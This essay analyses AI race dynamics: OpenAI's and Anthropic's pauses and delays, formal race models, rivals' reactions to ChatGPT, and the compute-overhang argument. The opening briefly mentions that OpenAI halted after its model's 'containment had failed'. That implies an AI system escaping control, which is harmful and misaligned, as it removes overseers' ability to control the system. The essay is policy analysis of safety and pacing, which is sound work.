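Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's halt that a leading company will slow down by choice. OpenAI stopped after its containment had failed, when continuing would have risked another incident and more political anger. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic acted "proactively". Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented the announcement as a sequel to his September essay calling for a slowdown.

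Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the rapid stage of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants governments to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second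 by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A leading company can evidently lose some weeks and stay near the front. OpenAI was still second in December after its two pauses, and Anthropic announced its delay while its own model ranked first. The delay's effect on Anthropic's position won't be clear until its next model comes out. OpenAI's pauses may also have set it back less than they seemed to, because it had other uses for its chips. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power.

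The companies have been slow to follow each other's example. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios observed that neither company was stopping. Anthropic's delay came three months later, for its own reasons. All the frontier companies signed a joint letter, but it was about "pacing" rather than pausing.

Amodei prefers to set an example while in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that it could run the safety race from second place. If he is right, a leader that slowed down and lost first place would keep most of its influence over safety, so it has less reason to refuse to slow down.

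A slowdown long enough to matter is a harder test. A company that adopted a waiting period alone would go 60 to 90 days without using its newest model to help develop the next one, which is about as long as any lead OpenAI has held since 2024. Its rivals would not have to wait unless a government required it. Asked about AI safety in September, Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

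## Whether OpenAI's pursuit of the lead sped up the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI was founded, models several teams competing to build the first AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A company that refuses to slow down unless its rivals do is behaving much as the model predicts. In the model, adding one more strong competitor makes the others less careful, which is a precise form of the charge against OpenAI.

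### Lead, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

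Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by dropping to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success and so the value of overtaking. If the second team stands aside, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success times what that success is worth to a rival. Overtaking pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes precautions up to

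**s = Δ / e**

and no further, or total safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

If one of two teams leads by 0.3 and their enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.8 instead, the second team could get 0.5 by overtaking and only 0.32 by standing aside, so it would overtake. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
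|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

A newcomer makes the race more dangerous because it shrinks the expected lead. A team without rivals would take every precaution. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.6, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five.

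On these assumptions, starting a competitor to Google in 2015 was a mistake. But in the model, every team's success is equally good for the world, and OpenAI's founders thought an AI built by Google alone might lead to a dictatorship. Anyone who shares that fear can accept the mathematics and still want a second team.

The model also leaves out time. Teams choose their precautions once, so they can't slow down, respond to each other or release weaker systems first, and safety research makes no progress. The model can therefore show why a closer race would be more dangerous, but not whether it would end sooner.

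### When rivals can hold back

A more recent model again includes time and reaches a more hopeful result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

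A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The firms' behavior depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which racing would cause a disaster. In the table, α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed.

| Effective hazard | General condition | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
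| 0.5 to 1 | Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

Pacing here means staying level with safety research once both firms have reached that level. In the middle row, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other would each earn a discounted profit of 0.40 if both paced and about 0.345 if both raced. A firm slightly ahead would earn only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival raced regardless. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone.

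OpenAI's founders expected others to build AGI whatever OpenAI did. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. American officials now express a similar belief about China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The two models also differ on openness. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most care when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that doesn't know it is a close second isn't tempted to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead unseen before its rival responds. Their result fits today's laboratories better, because laboratories can change course when they learn something new. It also supports letting outside evaluators see unreleased AI models.

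Neither paper tests real people, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward, but raised the risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one.

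The evidence on falling behind, which their title stresses, is weaker. It came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The players were also risking their own winnings, not a company or the public.

### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one company's launch hurrying another. According to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, which relays a New York Times report, Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT launched, and chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams across the company onto AI products. Pichai later said he had not used that phrase himself but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not deny that it happened. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch.

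Google had little to invent in those 68 days because Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model already well known because a Google engineer had called it sentient the year before (Fortune, 2023). NDTV quotes Pichai as saying in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He has a reason to make Google sound nearly ready, but LaMDA's existence supports his claim.

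Pichai also said that Google's chatbot still had many issues when ChatGPT came out, and that releasing it then would have been very risky. Google announced Bard about two months later. It may have fixed the worst problems by then, but Pichai's remark that "the window had shifted" suggests that Google also became willing to release a less finished product. Armstrong and colleagues predict this effect, which matters more for safety than the few months' difference in timing.

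The day after Google announced Bard, Satya Nadella and Altman presented a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Fortune (2023) quotes Nadella saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." The quote is unusually direct evidence that Microsoft wanted Google to react, and OpenAI's technology made the challenge credible. But Nadella was talking about the search market, where Microsoft had trailed Google for years and would have welcomed any technology that helped it compete. He later attributed his enthusiasm to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

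Google later put pressure on OpenAI in turn. OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, three years after Google had declared its own (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, 2025). By May 2026, Google was reporting 900 million regular users of Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, 2026).

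### The laboratories that came out of OpenAI

Anthropic has closer ties to OpenAI than Google does. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020, taking what they had learned from building GPT-3. By then Amodei had fallen out with Altman over Microsoft's power to block a merger. If OpenAI had kept his trust, Anthropic might not exist. But Amodei had argued for scale since 2017 and had worked at Google before that, so he might well have led a similar effort somewhere else.

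Rumours of an Anthropic chatbot then hurried OpenAI, leading Altman to order the launch of ChatGPT. Wink (2025) calls the rumour false in *Empire of AI*, a reader's notes on Karen Hao's book of the same name. Anthropic did have a chatbot, so the false part was presumably that its release was imminent. OpenAI was reacting to a competitor founded by its own former staff, and more openness between the two companies might have prevented the rush.

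Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI's board. He told the jury in his lawsuit that OpenAI was meant to keep companies like Google from controlling AI alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. By his account, xAI is a response to OpenAI abandoning that purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave a different explanation: "What he cares about is Elon Musk being on top" (Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026)). The judge found it ironic that Musk was building an AI company despite the risks his side described (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026)).

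Musk told OpenAI's leaders in 2018 that he would build a competitor to Google himself. ChatGPT probably affected when he did it and made it easier to raise money, but he had the ambition before OpenAI had a product.

### Rivals' spending

Spending is the hardest response to attribute to OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $31 billion in 2022, $32 billion in 2023 and $53 billion in 2024, and planned $75 billion for 2025. Spending barely rose in the year after ChatGPT came out, which suggests that Google first reacted by moving people and computers it already had. The later increase could reflect a race that OpenAI started, delayed by the time it takes to plan data centres, but it could also reflect growing demand from cloud customers and Google's own success with its models.

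OpenAI used its rivals' spending to justify its own, as in its lawyers' 2025 letter to California. By then each company could make the same argument, regardless of which one had started the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, the more firms there are, the larger the share each spends on speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

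In the model, OpenAI's fundraising looks better than its founding. Extra money always brings AGI sooner, but when few firms compete it can also lower the risk, because a richer firm can afford safety work as well as speed. The model also implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. OpenAI might therefore have influenced the race by holding back, a possibility the Charter does not mention.

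### Hao's and Toner's criticisms

In her book, as Wink quotes it, Karen Hao traces the AI boom to "the need to be first or to perish" and writes that "everything OpenAI did was the opposite of inevitable". A Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley would have got more than a billion dollars for a project without a clear purpose.

Her best evidence is that OpenAI did things that Google, its better-equipped rival, had chosen not to do. Google invented the Transformer and wanted to use it for search and translation, while Sutskever saw a design that OpenAI could keep making larger. OpenAI later transcribed YouTube videos for training data. Google owned YouTube but didn't do the same because of its own standards.

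Hao attributes this to a shared belief in scale. Sutskever thought a big enough network would become intelligent, Altman saw rapid scaling as the quickest way to dominance, and Brockman did the engineering, according to IBM's *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*. Hao calls scaling the "intellectually cheap" path and says OpenAI put speed ahead of efficiency, safety and exploratory research by treating AGI as a winner-takes-all contest (Tech Now's *Karen Hao*).

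If Hao is right, OpenAI shifted the competition among laboratories from ideas to scale. Competing on scale takes far more money, so fewer laboratories can take part, and the investors who supply the money want products. That pressure leaves companies less freedom to be careful, even if AGI arrives no sooner. But Hao's examples show only that Google was slower to take these steps. Google might still have taken them later, and a single decision to do so would have been enough to start the same kind of competition.

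Helen Toner, another critic, sat on OpenAI's board and co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that make the sender lose something if it fails to follow through. One example is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had released a similar product, which cost Anthropic revenue. The paper contrasts this with the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

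The hedge "appeared" is fair because the paper did not set out to measure this. Pichai's later comments about the risk of releasing Google's chatbot make the claim more plausible than it was at the time.

In an email that The New York Times reported in November 2023, Altman told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. A director who publicly praises a competitor creates a problem for a chief executive, but his reported complaint does not address the claim about corner-cutting. The Decoder, citing The New Yorker, reports that Altman was said to have played board members off against each other to get Toner removed. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he was back within five days.

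### If racing makes others race

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing may not benefit even the side that races. The race is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They object that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a side can do better by not racing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 4, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. If its rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing whatever the laboratory does, racing is worth 1.3 on average and restraint 0.3. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to race if the laboratory races, but only 40 per cent likely to race if the laboratory holds back, racing is still worth 1.3 but restraint is worth 1.8.

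OpenAI's case for keeping up depends on the first of these assumptions. Google's reaction to ChatGPT and OpenAI's reaction to the rumours about Anthropic both favour the second. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and that the least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. Secrecy also makes restraint hardest to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

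Restraint helps only if rivals notice it and respond. Anthropic withheld Claude from release in 2022, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. By June 2026 Anthropic had become the first frontier laboratory to explicitly ask for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It evidently no longer expected its own example to be enough.

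### Would others have scaled anyway?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that the growth in compute began without it. The 300,000-fold rise that OpenAI described in 2018 ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Since GPT-3 drew attention to scale in 2020, the compute used for leading language models has grown more slowly than it did during that rise. Many others also wanted to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though very few of them could have paid for a model like GPT-3.

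DeepMind could build large language models too, and by December 2020 it had trained Gopher, which was better than GPT-3 at most tasks. Gopher is the best single piece of evidence that someone else would have built large language models if OpenAI had not. But by then OpenAI had published its scaling laws and GPT-3, which together showed every other laboratory that a much larger model would be worth the money, so Gopher is not independent evidence.

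DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year. The argument that other labs would have done the same anyway is therefore much stronger for building large models than for releasing them. Without OpenAI, Google might have had equally capable systems for some time before the public or investors knew what they could do.

A second defence is that early release gave society a warning. Politicians paid little attention to GPT-3 and a great deal to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had held back and Google had waited until it had something as good as GPT-4, people would have met a much more capable system with no preparation. OpenAI can fairly claim that this would have been worse than early release.

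ChatGPT's launch alerted governments, but it also alerted investors and competitors, who moved faster. Google announced Bard 68 days later. California's law on frontier developers took effect more than three years after the launch, and Congress still hasn't created the licensing agency Altman asked for. The warning was valuable, but governments have used only part of the time it gave them, and companies have built stronger models in the meantime.

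### The compute overhang

In his 2023 essay on AGI, Altman offered a more ambitious defence, that going faster early makes the later stages slower and safer. He wrote that the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. One reason he gave was that an early start leaves less of a compute overhang.

Suppose the world's supply of suitable chips doubles every year, whatever AI laboratories do. If laboratories always use the full supply, their largest training run also doubles each year, and people can adjust to one step at a time. If they stop for four years and then start again with the full supply, the next run is 16 times larger than the last, so the pause delays progress but ends with a jump in capabilities.

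The argument assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend on the AI labs. That was roughly true when OpenAI wrote the Charter, because companies were making GPUs mainly for video games, graphics and general cloud computing. GPT-3 used hardware that would have existed anyway, and the argument was a respectable reason to scale early in that period.

The argument that scaling early uses up available compute is much weaker once AI creates the demand for compute, because early scaling then also adds to the supply. If early successes attract so much investment that the supply quadruples each year instead of doubling, after four years there is 256 times the original compute instead of 16 times.

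OpenAI's build-out is closer to this second case. Some of the chips for its planned 30 gigawatts would have gone to Google or Meta if OpenAI had not ordered them, but suppliers also expanded because they expected OpenAI to buy.

OpenAI could cause a jump by reassigning chips that are already in use, so it could not rule one out by answering that it uses its chips as they arrive and has no idle stock. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If researchers found a much better training method, OpenAI could move chips to final runs from experiments and from serving users, and spend more than ten times as much on those runs without buying more compute.

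The same chips could also run automated AI researchers, if OpenAI succeeds in building them. A laboratory with tens of gigawatts of chips could run a vast number of them from the first day, far more than one with a few thousand GPUs. In that case, the build-out would raise the chance of the sudden takeoff Altman wanted to avoid. The overhang argument is therefore a poor defence of the 2025 commitments, though it is a good defence of GPT-3.

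### How many months

Three comparisons give a rough idea of how much OpenAI brought forward.

| What OpenAI did first | Nearest alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Popular public chatbot, November 2022 | Google's, by Pichai's estimate | A few months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, trained by December 2020 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, announced December 2023, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released March 2024 | About 9 to 12 months |

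The gaps for the two models probably understate how long the world would have waited without OpenAI. The rivals knew from OpenAI's results that their investments were likely to pay off, and by 2023 they were hurrying because of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had also learned much of their craft at OpenAI.

However, the same gaps may overstate how much sooner AGI will arrive. Bringing GPT-4 forward by a year doesn't necessarily bring every later system forward by a year, because laboratories may still run into the same shortages of chips, electricity and ideas. The gaps also can't be added together, because a later GPT-3 would account for part of the delay to GPT-4. The alarm that ChatGPT caused may yet lead to a slowdown that offsets some of the acceleration.

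This evidence fits a lasting acceleration of between a few months and about two years. That range is a judgement, and someone who thinks Google would have kept its models private for much longer could defend a higher figure. The invented starting case for the break-even condition assumes that OpenAI's influence adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome and that each lost month reduces it by 0.2 points. Under those assumptions, racing stops being worthwhile at ten months of acceleration, which is well inside the range.
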